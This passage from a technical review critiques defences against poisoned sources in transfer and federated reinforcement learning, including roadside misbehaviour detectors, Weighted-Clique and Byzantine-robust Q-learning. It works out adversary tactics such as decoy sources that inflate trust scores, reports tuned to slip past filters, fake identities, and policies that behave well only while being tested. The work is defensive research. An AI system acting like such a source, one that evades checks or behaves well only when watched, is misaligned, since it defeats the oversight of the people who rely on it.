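The paper is inconsistent about where the samples come from. Its algorithm computes their rewards at the target, but the text describes them as collected in the source units' environments. If the text is right, the target would still depend on the messages in those samples, and it would need to know whether each message was false to recompute the rewards. If the source supplied that information, a source with flipped labels would pass its errors on to the target.

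Even in its own environment, the target needs trustworthy labels. A working roadside unit usually doesn't know which messages are false, which is why it needs a detector. An operator could prepare a small labelled set for the trials, but an adversary who corrupted that set could make bad policies look good. A labelled set also reduces the need for the sources' samples, because the target can work out from each label what both possible answers would earn. A robot has more to gain from the sources' samples, since it can't work out from the result of one action what another would have led to.

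### Results in three scenarios

Each transfer experiment used three sources, one of which was poisoned, and the learning curves are averages over three runs. *Enablers for intelligent security enforcement in V2X systems* (Sedar, Kalalas and colleagues, 2025), a project report on vehicle-to-everything (V2X) systems that reprints the method and results, contains the full figures.

The scenarios differ in what the target has to learn from its sources. In the first, the sources have already encountered the attack that the target will face. In the second, the sources have learned about Sybil attacks, in which one attacker uses several identities, but the target's training includes no Sybil attacks. In the third, each source has trained on only one variant of a position or speed attack, and the target has to detect all the variants.

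The table gives F-scores, each the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks the detector catches).

| What the target must detect | Learning alone | Label-flipped source included, threshold 0.5 | Policy-induced source included, threshold 0.5 | Honest sources only, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack, random position | 0.917 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
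| Known attack, random position offset | 0.913 | 0.983 | 0.986 | 0.985 |
| Unseen attack, random Sybil flooding | 0.491 | 0.714 | 0.715 | 0.715 |
| Unseen attack, disruptive Sybil flooding | 0.479 | 0.713 | 0.711 | 0.713 |
| Mixed position attacks | 0.374 | 0.882 | 0.877 | 0.884 |
| Mixed speed attacks | 0.370 | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.906 |

The result for known attacks is convincing, though the target already did well without transfer. For unseen attacks, the rise in F-score from below 0.5 to 0.71 is misleading. Accuracy was only 0.55 to 0.57, and the reported precision and recall imply that about 55 per cent of the test messages were attacks. A detector that raised an alarm for every message would have an accuracy of 0.55 and an F-score of 0.71. The detectors trained with transfer raised an alarm for more than 96 per cent of messages.

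Sedar and colleagues interpret the near-perfect recall as success in detecting unexpected attacks, but almost all genuine messages also triggered false alarms. The figures for learning alone imply that only about 47 per cent of the messages were attacks, so the two sets of figures may come from different mixes of traffic.

The printed algorithm may explain this failure. If the target's environment contains no Sybil attacks, running a source's policy there produces no samples of them. To learn about such an attack, the target would need samples from the source's environment, which it cannot check independently. Generating its own samples protects the target from false records but limits it to situations that its own environment can produce.

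The results for mixed attacks are stronger. About 30 per cent of those messages were attacks, so raising an alarm every time would give an F-score of 0.46, far below the 0.88 to 0.91 that the detectors achieved with transfer. However, the size of the improvement is hard to interpret, because the target that learned alone had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than random guessing, although lone learners had reached 0.91 or more on two of the three position attacks separately.

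With transfer, the target also needed 17 to 62 per cent fewer episodes and 36 to 71 per cent less computing time to match the best return it reached in 250 episodes without transfer. The savings were smallest for unseen attacks. An episode with transfer may not involve the same amount of data as one without, because the algorithm as printed collects samples with the source policies as well as the target's own.

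### How much the trust filter contributed

The F-scores with and without the poisoned source differ by less than 0.01 on every task. Sedar and colleagues attribute this to taking a smaller share of samples from less trusted sources and to selecting samples individually. Either could be responsible, but the experiments cannot confirm this because they did not include a target trained on every source's samples without filtering. If such a target had done equally well, the trust scores would not have contributed to the result.

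The poisoned source might have done little harm for several other reasons. Its samples carried correct rewards if the target generated them itself, and the later phase of ordinary learning would have diluted any bad ones. The detector itself may also resist poisoning. *Misbehaviour detection and trustworthy collaboration in vehicular communication networks*, a 2024 doctoral thesis that presents the same transfer method, reports that the detector withstood data poisoning even under severe manipulation. However, the poisoned sources in the transfer study earned clearly lower rewards than the honest ones during their own training.

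The training returns show a larger difference than the F-scores. This table averages the reported figures over the six tasks.

| | Learning alone | Label-flipped source included | Policy-induced source included | Honest sources only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes to match the best return of learning alone | 250 | 153 | 146 | 147 |
| Best return | 0.65 | 1.76 | 1.25 | 1.93 |

Including the policy-induced source did not slow the target's early progress, but the target's best return was lower on all six tasks than with honest sources only. This suggests that the stricter threshold had some benefit, though the evidence is weak because each figure comes from three runs and a best return depends partly on luck. Even with the policy-induced source, the target did better on average than it did alone.

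In the mixed-attack scenario, excluding the poisoned source hardly changed the target's F-score, although that source was the only one trained on random offsets and its exclusion could have deprived the target of useful knowledge. Either the target had learned enough from the honest sources to recognise the third variant, or the poisoned source had little to add.

### Why a relative trust score can mislead

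A trust score of 1 means only that a source did better than the others in the trial. Three honest sources with returns of 90, 88 and 86 get scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. At a threshold of 0.5, the target rejects the third, although it is nearly as good as the first. Three bad sources with returns of 10, 4 and 2 get scores of 1, 0.25 and 0. The target accepts the first and takes all its transferred samples from that source.

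A detector can get a return of 10 without catching a single attack. Suppose a correct alarm adds 2 to the return, a correct "genuine" adds 1, a false alarm subtracts 1 and a missed attack subtracts 2. In a trial of 100 messages with 30 attacks, a perfect detector gets 130. A detector that never raises an alarm gets 70 − 60 = 10. As the best of the three bad sources, it would get full trust.

Sedar and colleagues note that reputation systems commonly treat 0.5 as neutral or use it as a threshold. There, 0.5 can mean that there is no evidence either way. After this rescaling, 0.5 is only the midpoint between the worst and best returns in the group, so its meaning changes whenever a source joins or leaves.

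The rescaling also conflicts with the reported experiments. It always gives the worst source a score of 0 and therefore no samples, so a single poisoned source among three can reach 0.5 only by outperforming an honest source in the trial, which would then get 0. Yet the study reports that the poisoned source took part at a threshold of 0.5 and dropped out at 0.8. Either the poisoned source outperformed an honest one, or the experiments used a different scaling from the printed one. If the printed formula was used, the poisoned source supplied between 33 and 44 per cent of the transferred samples.

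An adversary who controls two sources can exploit the formula by using one to raise the other's score. Suppose that two honest sources earn 90 and 88 and a corrupted one earns 50, which gives it a score of 0. The adversary then adds a decoy that answers every message wrongly and earns −130. This widens the range from 40 to 220 and raises the corrupted source's score to 180/220, or 0.82. The target rejects the decoy, but the corrupted source passes even the stricter threshold of 0.8 and supplies 29 per cent of the transferred samples.

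Chance causes a similar problem when sources are equally good. If five sources supply the same ramp policy and the robot runs each copy ten times, it might count 9, 8, 8, 7 and 6 successes. The scores would be 1, 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, so a threshold of 0.5 would exclude two of the five identical policies.

*Misbehavior-aware on-demand collaborative intrusion detection system using distributed ensemble learning for VANET* (Ghaleb, Saeed and colleagues, 2020) uses a rule that avoids some of these errors. In a VANET, a network of vehicles that communicate directly, each vehicle evaluates the classifiers it receives from others and excludes those that fall far below the lower boundary of a box plot. In the usual box plot, that boundary lies 1.5 times the interquartile range below the lower quartile. For returns of 90, 89, 88, 87 and 86, the boundary is 84, so the vehicle keeps all five. But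 it would also keep all five if they earned 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, because none is unusually low compared with the others.

To reject a group in which every source is bad, the target needs a standard that does not depend on the sources. It could require each source to beat a trivial policy, such as never raising an alarm, by more than chance would explain. A stricter test would compare the source with the target's own current policy. A decoy source cannot affect either comparison. The target can still rank the sources that pass and give more samples to the better ones.

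### Two opposite rules for keeping samples

The rule for keeping individual samples is based on self-imitation learning, which Oh and colleagues introduced in 2018. As Tao and colleagues describe it, the agent compares the return that followed a past action with its value estimate, and trains on the action only if the return was higher. The best policy does at least as well on average as any other, so a return above the estimate means the estimate is probably too low.

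Sedar and colleagues define their version as

Q*(s, a) ≥ y > Q(s, a)

where Q* is the value under the best policy and Q is the target's current estimate. The target would therefore keep samples that turned out better than it expected. But the paper's algorithm keeps a sample if Q(s, a) ≥ y, which selects those that turned out as expected or worse. The 2025 project report repeats both versions, so the published descriptions do not settle which rule the experiments used.

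The choice determines whether an inflated reward can get through. Suppose a source with flipped labels calls an attack message genuine, with the same rewards as in the earlier example. Its records show a reward of 1 for this answer, but the true reward is −2. The target's current estimate for the answer is −0.5, and the episode ends after this message, so y equals the reward.

| Reward used for y | Keep if y > Q | Keep if Q ≥ y |
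|---|---|---|
| Source's record: 1 | Keep; the target learns to miss the attack | Discard |
| Recomputed: −2 | Discard | Keep; the target learns that missing the attack is costly |

The rule in the definition is safe only if the target recomputes the reward. Otherwise, a source could get almost any sample accepted by reporting a high enough reward, because the rule favors samples with unexpectedly good results.

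The algorithm's rule has the target learn from a poisoned source's mistakes. This can work for a detector with two answers, because lowering the value of the wrong answer makes the detector more likely to choose the right one. The F-scores therefore can't be used to tell which rule the experiments used. But the algorithm's rule discards most of an honest source's correct answers early in training, when the target's estimates are still low. It would then work against the trust scores, which give the largest share of samples to the sources with the fewest mistakes.

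Both rules distort value estimates when outcomes are random. Suppose the robot correctly estimates the ramp's success rate at 0.80. Since y is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, keeping only better results pushes the estimate towards 1, and keeping only worse ones pushes it towards 0. Tao and colleagues limited this problem by not using the teacher's samples to train the network that estimates values. Sedar and colleagues used a single Q-network both to estimate values and to choose actions, so the selected samples affected the estimates directly.

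### Whether y is a lower bound

The definition also assumes that y never exceeds the best achievable value, Q*. The theory that Sedar and colleagues cite supports only the claim that the expected return of any policy is at most Q*. A single return can exceed Q* through luck.

The Bellman target lacks this guarantee because it includes the target agent's own estimate of the next state's value. Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.9, and the next state is worth 5, but the target agent values it at 10. Then y is 9, while Q* is 4.5. If the current estimate is 6, the rule in the definition keeps the sample, and training on it moves the estimate further from the true value. Such errors are common early in training, which is when this method uses transferred samples. The maximum in the Bellman target makes overestimates more likely because it tends to pick the action whose value the network has overestimated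 most.

The target does not know Q*, so it cannot test whether Q* ≥ y. But it runs the source's policy in its own environment, so it could record the full discounted return that follows each action and use that in place of y. This would restore the original logic of self-imitation learning and remove the dependence on the estimated next-state value. If outcomes are random, the target would have to average returns over repeated attempts before treating them as a lower bound on Q*.

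### The cost and danger of trials

Trials use up some of the practice that transfer is meant to save. The smallest saving in the study was 42 episodes out of 250. With three sources, 14 trial episodes for each would cancel that saving. The target can make up part of this loss by training on the trial samples, since they come from its own environment.

Short trials can also rank the sources wrongly. If each policy's return has a standard deviation of σ across episodes, the target needs about 8σ²/δ² episodes per source for a true difference of δ between two sources' mean returns to equal two standard errors. With σ at 20 and δ at 10, that is 32 episodes per source, or 160 for five sources. It makes sense to stop testing a source early if its policy is clearly worse than the target's own.

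Trials in the roadside experiments were harmless because they used recorded messages. A live unit could test the source's detector almost as safely by running it on real messages without acting on its alarms. The detector's output would not affect the messages vehicles sent, so the unit could score that output later, once it had reliable labels.

A robot cannot test a driving policy this way, because the next state depends on what the robot does. An untrusted policy might drive it off the ramp in the first trial. The robot's operator could test the policy in a simulator first, then run it at low speed with limits on the actions it can take and a person ready to stop it. Each precaution makes the trial less like normal operation. A simulator may leave out the situation in which the policy fails, and a low-speed trial may not show how the policy behaves at full speed.

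The policy file can itself be dangerous if it contains executable code. The target should accept only numerical weights and load them into a network it built.

### Sources that behave well only during the trial

An adversary who knows about the trial could submit a good policy for testing and replace it afterwards. The target can prevent this by keeping its own copy of the tested policy and using only that copy to generate samples. Each new version from the source then needs a new trial.

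This does not help if the tested policy already behaves badly, but only in rare situations. After 20 trial episodes without a failure, the target can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the policy fails in fewer than 14 per cent of episodes. A policy may also be able to detect when it is being tested. The detectors in the study receive the time of each message as an input, so a policy could in principle behave well until a certain date. The target can make this harder by withholding inputs the task does not require, mixing trial episodes with ordinary ones and repeating the tests at unpredictable times.

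It is harder to test a source on situations the target has not encountered. If the target has never faced a Sybil attack, it cannot learn from its trials whether a source's detector ignores such attacks. It also cannot give an honest source credit for handling them well.

If the target generates every sample itself, a policy that passes the trial and later turns bad still cannot falsify rewards or next states. But it can waste the target's practice, take dangerous actions or steer the samples away from situations where the target needs them. The target should therefore keep measuring the return of each source's policy during training and reduce that policy's share of samples if the return falls. The target will detect the change only after some bad actions, so the limits on what an untrusted policy can do should stay in force after the trial.

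## Finding corrupted sources by comparing them with one another

A trial run shows how well a source's policy works, but not whether the source's stored samples are accurate. When several sources report on the same action, the target can compare their reports without using any of its own practice. False reports are easier to spot the more closely the reliable sources agree. The comparison works best when reliable sources outnumber corrupted ones and all the sources work in the same environment.

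### Why the target should keep samples sorted by source

Suppose 100 sources each report 100 attempts at the ramp, where the true success rate is 0.80, but ten of them are corrupted and report only failures. If the target merges all the samples, it gets a success rate of 0.72, which could also come from accurate samples of a slightly steeper ramp. If it keeps the samples sorted by source, the ten corrupted sources stand out with success rates of zero, while the other 90 cluster around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.04.

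The corrupted sources could avoid detection by reporting a success rate of 0.72, two standard deviations below the true rate, but this would lower the overall average by only 0.008. With 10,000 attempts from each source, the standard deviation would be 0.004, and reporting a rate two standard deviations too low would reduce the average by less than 0.001. If the data are merged without comparing sources, ten sources that report only failures lower the average by 0.08, regardless of batch size.

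Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this for classification in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*. They consider N sources with m samples each, where an adversary can rewrite all the data from a fraction α of the sources. For a learner that merges the data, they construct a case in which its error exceeds α/(8(1 − α)) with probability above 1/20, even though a perfect classifier exists. More data does not remove this error. A learner that keeps each source's data separate can approach the best possible error as m grows, if the adversary controls fewer than half the sources. With m fixed, the adversary can still cause an error of order α/m, however many sources are added.

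### How Weighted-Clique works

Chen and colleagues use source labels in an algorithm called Weighted-Clique, which estimates an average from batches of any size. The target first chooses three numbers. α is the largest fraction of sources that it thinks an adversary might control, δ is the probability of failure it will accept, and σ limits the spread of individual outcomes. For outcomes between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 is always enough. With m sources, the algorithm takes these steps:

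1. Compute each source's average and count its samples.
2. Find the (2αm + 1)th largest batch, and count every larger batch as if it were that size.
3. Build an interval around each source's average that extends σ√(2 log(2m/δ)/n) in both directions, where n is the clipped batch size.
4. Find the largest group of sources whose intervals all share at least one point.
5. Average the reports in that group, weighting each by its clipped batch size.

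Suppose the robot sets δ to 0.1 and allows for two corrupted sources among its five, so α is 0.4. Since 2αm + 1 = 5, the algorithm clips every batch to the size of the smallest. C's 400 samples therefore count as 100, and every interval extends 0.152 in each direction.

| Source | Reported rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| A (honest, same environment) | 0.79 | 0.638 to 0.942 |
| B (honest, wet floor) | 0.55 | 0.398 to 0.702 |
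| C (crude liar) | 0.10 | −0.052 to 0.252 |
| D (careful liar) | 0.70 | 0.548 to 0.852 |
| E (honest, same environment) | 0.82 | 0.668 to 0.972 |

The intervals for A, B, D and E all overlap between 0.668 and 0.702. The algorithm drops C and averages the other four reports to get 0.715, which is much closer to the true rate of 0.80 than the 0.41 from pooling. But the average still includes the reports from the careful liar and the source with the wet floor.

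An adversary that knows the rule can do more harm. D could report 0.52 instead of 0.70 and still belong to the largest group, lowering the estimate to 0.67. If C and D both reported 0.49, their intervals would just reach those of A and B but not E's. The algorithm would then keep A, B, C and D, drop the honest source E, and return 0.58.

Larger batches narrow the intervals, which makes such lies harder. The next table assumes that all five sources send the same number of samples and that their reported rates are unchanged.

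| Samples from each source | Sources kept | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | A, B, D, E | 0.715 |
| 200 | A, D, E | 0.770 |
| 1,200 | A, E | 0.805 |

With 200 samples from each source, the algorithm can separate the wet floor from the robot's ramp. It needs more than 1,100 to separate D from A. At some sample sizes in between, two groups tie for largest, and Chen and colleagues give no rule for choosing between them.

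### The error bound and the limit of one half

Chen and colleagues prove that, when α is below one half, the distance between the estimate and the true average is at most

2σ√(2 log(2/δ)) / √S + 8αm√n_cut · σ√(2 log(2m/δ)) / S

where n_cut is the clipping size and S is the total number of samples after clipping. Their theorem gives this bound a probability of at least 1 − δ, although the printed proof gives 1 − 2δ. The first term is the chance error that remains even if every source is honest. The second limits the harm from corrupted sources. When all batches have n samples, the second term is proportional to α/√n, apart from a logarithm, so it shrinks as each source sends more samples but not as more sources join.

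For the robot, the two terms are 0.11 and 0.49, giving a bound of 0.60. This is almost useless for a rate between 0 and 1, and the actual error was only 0.085. To reduce the second term to 0.05, the robot would need about 9,400 samples from each source.

The proof requires an honest majority, because if half the sources were corrupt, they could form an overlapping group as large as the honest one. The intervals of all honest sources probably contain the true average, so they overlap. The largest overlapping group is therefore at least as big as the honest group and leaves out at most αm sources. Since at least 2αm + 1 batches have the full clipped size, at least αm + 1 of them remain in the group, and at least one of these must be honest. Every corrupt source in the group must have an interval that overlaps this honest one, which limits how far its report can be from the truth. For batches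 of equal size, the limit is three times the interval's half-width, or 0.46 in the robot's case.

Clipping does not make full use of a large honest batch, but no other method can either. Suppose two honest sources each have a million samples with a success rate of 0.80, and two dishonest sources each send a million with a rate of 0.85. A third honest source has 100 samples. The target cannot tell which large batches are honest by comparing them with one another, so it must rely on the small batch, whose success rate has a standard error of 0.04. Chen and colleagues prove that the error must be at least of order 1/√N, where N is the number of samples in the smallest (1 − 2α)m honest batches, even if the target knows that those batches are honest.

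### Learning a policy from the comparison

Chen and colleagues use Weighted-Clique to estimate Q-values in two learning algorithms, both for environments with a limited number of states and actions. A central server works backwards from the end of an episode, collecting from each source its number of samples and its average Bellman target for every state and action. Weighted-Clique combines the averages and gives an error bound for the result.

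In the online algorithm, Byzan-UCBVI, the agents continue to explore. The server adds the error bound to each estimated Q-value, which encourages agents to try little-known actions. All honest agents follow the same policy, which keeps their batches similar in size. Each honest agent requests an update only when one of its sample counts has doubled. The server also limits the number of updates each agent can trigger, so a dishonest agent cannot flood it with requests.

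The honest agents' regret is their total shortfall in expected return compared with the best policy. Over K episodes, it grows in proportion to √(mK) + αm√K, ignoring logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. With 100 agents (m = 100), ten of them corrupt (α = 0.1), this is 20√K. If the 90 honest agents learned separately, their combined regret would be about 90√K on the same scale, so they benefit from cooperating even with corrupt agents in the group.

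The offline algorithm, Byzan-PEVI, learns from a fixed set of records. It subtracts the error bound from each Q-value, which makes it less likely to choose poorly documented actions. If fewer than 2αm + 1 sources have samples of an action in some state, the algorithm gives that action the lowest possible value. This avoids relying on reports that the server can't check, but it may rule out good actions that only a few honest sources have tried.

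These algorithms tolerate a smaller share of corrupted sources than Weighted-Clique. The online guarantee requires α to be at most (1 − 1/m)/3, and the offline guarantee requires it to be below one third. The robot has two corrupted sources out of five, which exceeds both limits. It would need at least seven sources for either guarantee to apply with two corrupted ones. Chen and colleagues leave the extension to function approximation, including neural networks, as an open question.

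More recent work handles agents that visit different parts of the environment. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, divide learning into periods during which the Q-values stay fixed. Each agent averages its Bellman targets over the whole period, and the server combines these averages with a trimmed mean, which limits the effect of extreme reports, before updating the Q-values. Bellman targets from single steps vary so much that even honest agents' reports would differ widely, so averaging before the comparison makes false reports easier to distinguish from honest ones.

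With N agents, T samples per agent and a fraction ε of agents corrupted, their error bound scales as 1/√(λNT) + ε/√(λT), where λ is the share of samples that go to the least visited state and action. They also prove that an error of order ε/√T is unavoidable. In *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (2026), the same researchers use a median-of-means estimator and show that the error approaches zero as the number of samples grows without limit. In both papers, all the agents work in the same environment.

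### Comparing sources pair by pair

Unlike Weighted-Clique, the learner that Konstantinov and colleagues propose does not require the target to set α in advance. It measures the discrepancy between every pair of data sets, defined as the largest difference in average error that any available predictor shows between them. It accepts a source if the discrepancy between that source and at least half of the others is below a threshold, then trains on all the data from accepted sources. Any accepted source must be close to at least one honest source, so including it does limited harm.

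On the ramp, the discrepancy between two sources is the gap between their success rates. To pass, each of the five sources must be close to at least two others. The table gives the gap between each source and its second-closest neighbour, which is the lowest threshold that would admit that source.

| Source | Lowest threshold that admits it |
|---|---|
| A (honest, same environment) | 0.09 |
| B (honest, wet floor) | 0.24 |
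| C (crude liar) | 0.60 |
| D (careful liar) | 0.12 |
| E (honest, same environment) | 0.12 |

A threshold of 0.15 admits A, D and E, whose average is 0.77. This is better than Weighted-Clique's estimate from the same reports, but the threshold is illustrative, and the theory would require a looser one for such small batches. No threshold can exclude the careful liar D without excluding the honest source E, because E's closest neighbours are A and D, and E needs D's agreement to pass.

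### Comparing sources with a small trusted data set

A trusted data set removes the need for an honest majority. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, measure the discrepancy dᵢ between each source and a small reference set that the learner trusts. They then choose weights αᵢ, which must be non-negative and add up to 1, to minimise

Σ αᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the number of samples from source i. The first part favours sources that resemble the reference set. The second favours spreading the weight over many samples, and λ sets the balance. When λ is very large, the method merges all the data. When it is close to zero, the method uses only the closest source, or the reference set itself if that is one of the sources.

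Suppose the robot uses its ten trials as the reference set, includes them as a source, and sets λ to 1. Source A then receives about half the weight, E receives 44 per cent and the robot's own trials receive the rest. B, C and D receive none, and the estimate is 0.80. But if the robot had seen seven successes instead of eight, D would receive 87 per cent of the weight and the estimate would be 0.70. The method does not require an honest majority, but the reference set has to be large enough to represent the robot's environment.

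Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method with larger reference sets. In one experiment, they classified reviews of 957 Amazon products as positive or negative. Each product in turn supplied 100 trusted reviews, and each of the others supplied 100 untrusted ones. The table gives the average error.

| Method | Classification error |
|---|---|
| Weighted sources | 28.9% |
| Trusted reviews only | 30.1% |
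| All reviews merged | 31.2% |
| Median-based methods | 32.5% to 32.9% |

The improvement over using only trusted reviews is modest, but it was more consistent in a second experiment, on 85 yes-or-no questions about animal pictures. One group of 500 images was the reference set, and 59 other groups of 500 were the sources. The researchers corrupted some sources in six ways, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the images. With 50 of the 59 sources corrupted, the method did significantly better than using the reference set alone in 442 of 510 combinations of question and corruption, and never significantly worse. It also beat the median-based methods in at least 502 combinations. When all 59 sources were corrupted, it performed about as well as the reference set alone.

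These experiments cover mismatch and crude corruption, but not corruption designed to evade the weights. The theory doesn't cover it either, because it assumes that each source draws its samples independently from a fixed distribution. An adversary that picks individual samples after seeing the reference set could make the discrepancy look small and still cause harm, so the target should keep the reference set private. But Konstantinov and Lampert suggest sharing it with sources that cannot reveal their own data, so that each source can compute its own discrepancy. They mention trusted hardware as a way to ensure that sources do this correctly.

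### Choosing advisers without identifying the liars

A target can also reduce a malicious agent's influence without identifying that agent. *Differentially Private Malicious Agent Avoidance in Multiagent Advising Learning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to action advice. A student agent chooses its teachers by the rewards associated with them, and the method adds random noise to those rewards. It also gives each agent a privacy budget, which limits how often the agents communicate.

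The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one record alters the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The survey *More Than Privacy* (2020) describes a similar selection that uses the exponential mechanism, a standard way to make a private choice. In its usual form, the mechanism chooses an adviser with probability proportional to exp(εq/(2Δ)), where q is the adviser's score and Δ is the most that one record can change it.

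Suppose an honest adviser averages a reward of 0.8 over ten pieces of advice and a malicious one averages 0.1, with each reward between 0 and 1. One record can then change a score by at most 0.1. With ε at 1, the student chooses the malicious adviser 3 per cent of the time. Lowering ε to 0.1, which strengthens privacy, raises this to 41 per cent. Stronger privacy makes the student more likely to follow bad advice because it weakens the effect of true evidence as well as false evidence.

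The two advisers are distinguished by their scores rather than by the noise. *More Than Privacy* assumes that the malicious adviser always gives false advice, which soon lowers its score. An adviser that gave good advice most of the time and lied only in one dangerous state would keep a high score. The privacy guarantee is also limited, because it covers a change to only one record. An adversary that can falsify k records can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^(kε), so the guarantee offers little protection against a source that controls its entire history.

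### When honest sources work in different environments

Chen and colleagues assume that all honest agents sample from the same environment, and B violates this assumption. The robot set α to 0.4 to allow for two liars, but three of its five sources, B, C and D, report rates that do not match its ramp. These three misled the robot less than they could have because they disagree with one another. If C and D copied B's rate of 0.55 and each source supplied 200 samples, the three would form the largest group and the estimate would be 0.55. More samples would only make the wrong group easier to separate from A and E.

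A stricter comparison cannot solve this problem in general. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) gives a construction that can be adapted to the ramp. Suppose that three of five sources report 0.70, one reports 0.60 and one 0.80, and that two of the five are lying. The honest sources could be the one at 0.60 and two at 0.70, which average 0.67, or the one at 0.80 and two at 0.70, which average 0.73. The reports are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can give the right average in both. The paper shows that this ambiguity remains even if every source reveals the whole distribution of its data, so unlimited samples would not help.

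*On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (2024) proves a similar result for agents that estimate the value of a policy. Agent 1 always receives a reward of 1, agent 2 a reward of 2, and so on. With five agents, the honest average is 3.5 if agent 1 is corrupted and 2.5 if agent 5 is. In both cases the corrupted agent follows the protocol, so agents 2 to 4 receive the same messages and must give the same answer. *Communication with Adversarial Users* (2026), a survey, states more generally that agents can reliably compute only quantities that stay the same under every manipulation statistically indistinguishable from honest behaviour.

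A limit on how much honest sources can differ makes the problem solvable up to a point. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, study agents that train a shared model by sending gradients, the changes to the model that would reduce each agent's error. They describe the honest differences with two numbers. G limits how far the honest gradients can differ even at the best shared model, and B limits how quickly these differences grow as the model gets worse. They prove that learning is possible only if the corrupted fraction is below

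1 / (2 + B²)

When B is 0, this is the usual limit of one half. It falls to one third when B is 1 and to one sixth when B is 2. For two corrupted agents out of five, B would have to be below about 0.7.

Even below this limit, some error remains because differences between honest agents can mask corruption. With f corrupted agents out of n, the error is at least proportional to G²f/(n − (2 + B²)f), regardless of how much data the agents have. When n is 5 and B is 0, the factor that multiplies G² rises from 1/3 with one corrupted agent to 2 with two. In Maity and Mitra's shared environment, by contrast, the error from corruption disappears as each agent collects more samples.

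The proof by Allouah and colleagues again relies on two equally plausible honest groups, so it does not give the target a way to tell mismatch from corruption. However, its result concerns the average error over all honest agents, while the robot's goal is only to do well on its own ramp, which can be easier. Konstantinov and colleagues describe a 2018 result by Mingda Qiao on sources that have different inputs but the same correct labels. Despite corruption, a learner can find a good classifier for each source, but not a single classifier that works for all of them.

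Advice on when to cooperate also depends on this goal. *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) recommends cooperation when the honest agents' data differ greatly and each agent has few samples, because its goal is for every model to work on the combined data. For the robot, a source that differs greatly is less useful. *CAESAR* (2024) addresses a problem closer to the robot's. It assigns agents to several environments without telling them which other agents share theirs. For each agent, a server selects a group of agents and averages their Q-values.

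In a single round of training, identical samples from B and a liar would have the same effect on the robot's estimate, so the robot does not need to determine whether B is honest. B's honesty matters in later rounds, because a liar can send accurate samples until the robot trusts it and then send false ones.

The operator needs evidence from outside the samples to tell the two explanations apart. Someone could inspect B's floor or test a trusted robot on it. The operator could also change the acceptance rule without warning, since honest rates would stay the same while an adversary might adjust its reports. This last test gives only weak evidence, because a patient adversary could leave its reports unchanged.

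### Fake identities and a corrupted majority

Every method that relies on an honest majority also needs an accurate count of the sources. If C divides its 400 samples equally among five names, those names form the largest group among nine apparent sources, and Weighted-Clique returns 0.10. Clipping prevents one source from gaining influence with a very large batch, but it does not stop one operator from sending many small batches under different names, which is how the Sybil attacks in the roadside study worked.

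The target can limit such attacks by counting operators instead of names. It could require a certificate that costs money or is tied to a physical machine, then combine each operator's samples into one batch before comparing them. This stops C from gaining votes cheaply, but it does not stop an adversary that compromises several real operators. It may also group honest robots that work in quite different places.

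*Game of Coding* (2024) analyses a different defence, in which the collector accepts the reports only if the gap between the highest and lowest is small enough. Additional fake reports inside that range do not change the gap. The paper proves that the acceptance probability and the mean squared error are the same in the two scenarios it compares, even though one contains more reports. However, a single extreme report can make the collector reject everything. On the ramp, C's report of 0.10 alone would widen the gap from 0.27 to 0.72. The defence is therefore suited to use against adversaries that gain from having their reports accepted, not those that only want to stop the target from learning.

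An honest majority overall may also fail to protect a particular action. Suppose two of ten sources are corrupt, and only three sources, including both corrupt ones, have crossed a narrow bridge. The target then has one honest report about the bridge and two false ones. Maity and Mitra therefore require an honest majority among the sources that visit each state and action, and their server compares only those sources. The server also needs accurate information about which sources visit each state, because a corrupt source could claim to have visited all of them, and its false reports would have the most influence in states that few sources visit.

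When most sources are corrupted, agreement between them can be worse than no evidence because it makes a false answer look well supported. A trusted reference set can still expose the corrupted sources, as it did when they made up 50 out of 59, but only for actions that the set covers. For the bridge, the robot needs trusted samples of a crossing or of something known to behave the same way. Until it has these, it should treat the value of crossing as unknown, however many sources agree.

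## Limiting the harm of what gets through, and testing the filter

Every filter admits some bad samples, because one strict enough to exclude a careful liar such as D would also exclude honest sources whose figures are off by chance. The target therefore needs a learning method that tolerates some false data and a way to undo the damage if it later discovers a lie.

### Learning from partly false data

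In the worst case that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the loss from altering a fraction ε of the samples grows with d, the number of features, because an adversary can concentrate its changes. Suppose that 10,000 samples cover 100 state-action pairs evenly. An adversary who can alter 1 per cent of the samples can alter all 100 samples of one pair. The learner then has no reliable data on that pair, although 99 per cent of its data are accurate. Choosing in advance which actions to sample doesn't prevent this, because at least one of the 100 pairs must receive 1 per cent of the samples or fewer.

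Their algorithm is a robust form of least-squares value iteration. It works backwards from the last step of the episode, and at each step it fits a linear model to the Bellman targets with robust regression, a method whose error stays limited when some data are false. If the data cover the environment poorly, the algorithm also subtracts a penalty from the Q-values of actions with little supporting data.

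When the data cover everything, the part of the shortfall due to corruption is at most of order H³ε/ξ, where H is the number of steps in an episode, ε is the corrupted fraction of the data, and ξ measures coverage. More data does not reduce this bound if ε stays the same. If every state-action pair has its own feature, ξ is the share of samples that the rarest pair receives. With ε at 0.01 and ξ at 0.05, the adversary could replace a fifth of that pair's samples. For ten-step episodes, the bound is then 200 before constants, although no return can exceed 10. The formula therefore shows which factors make corruption worse, but it seldom gives a useful figure for a particular system.

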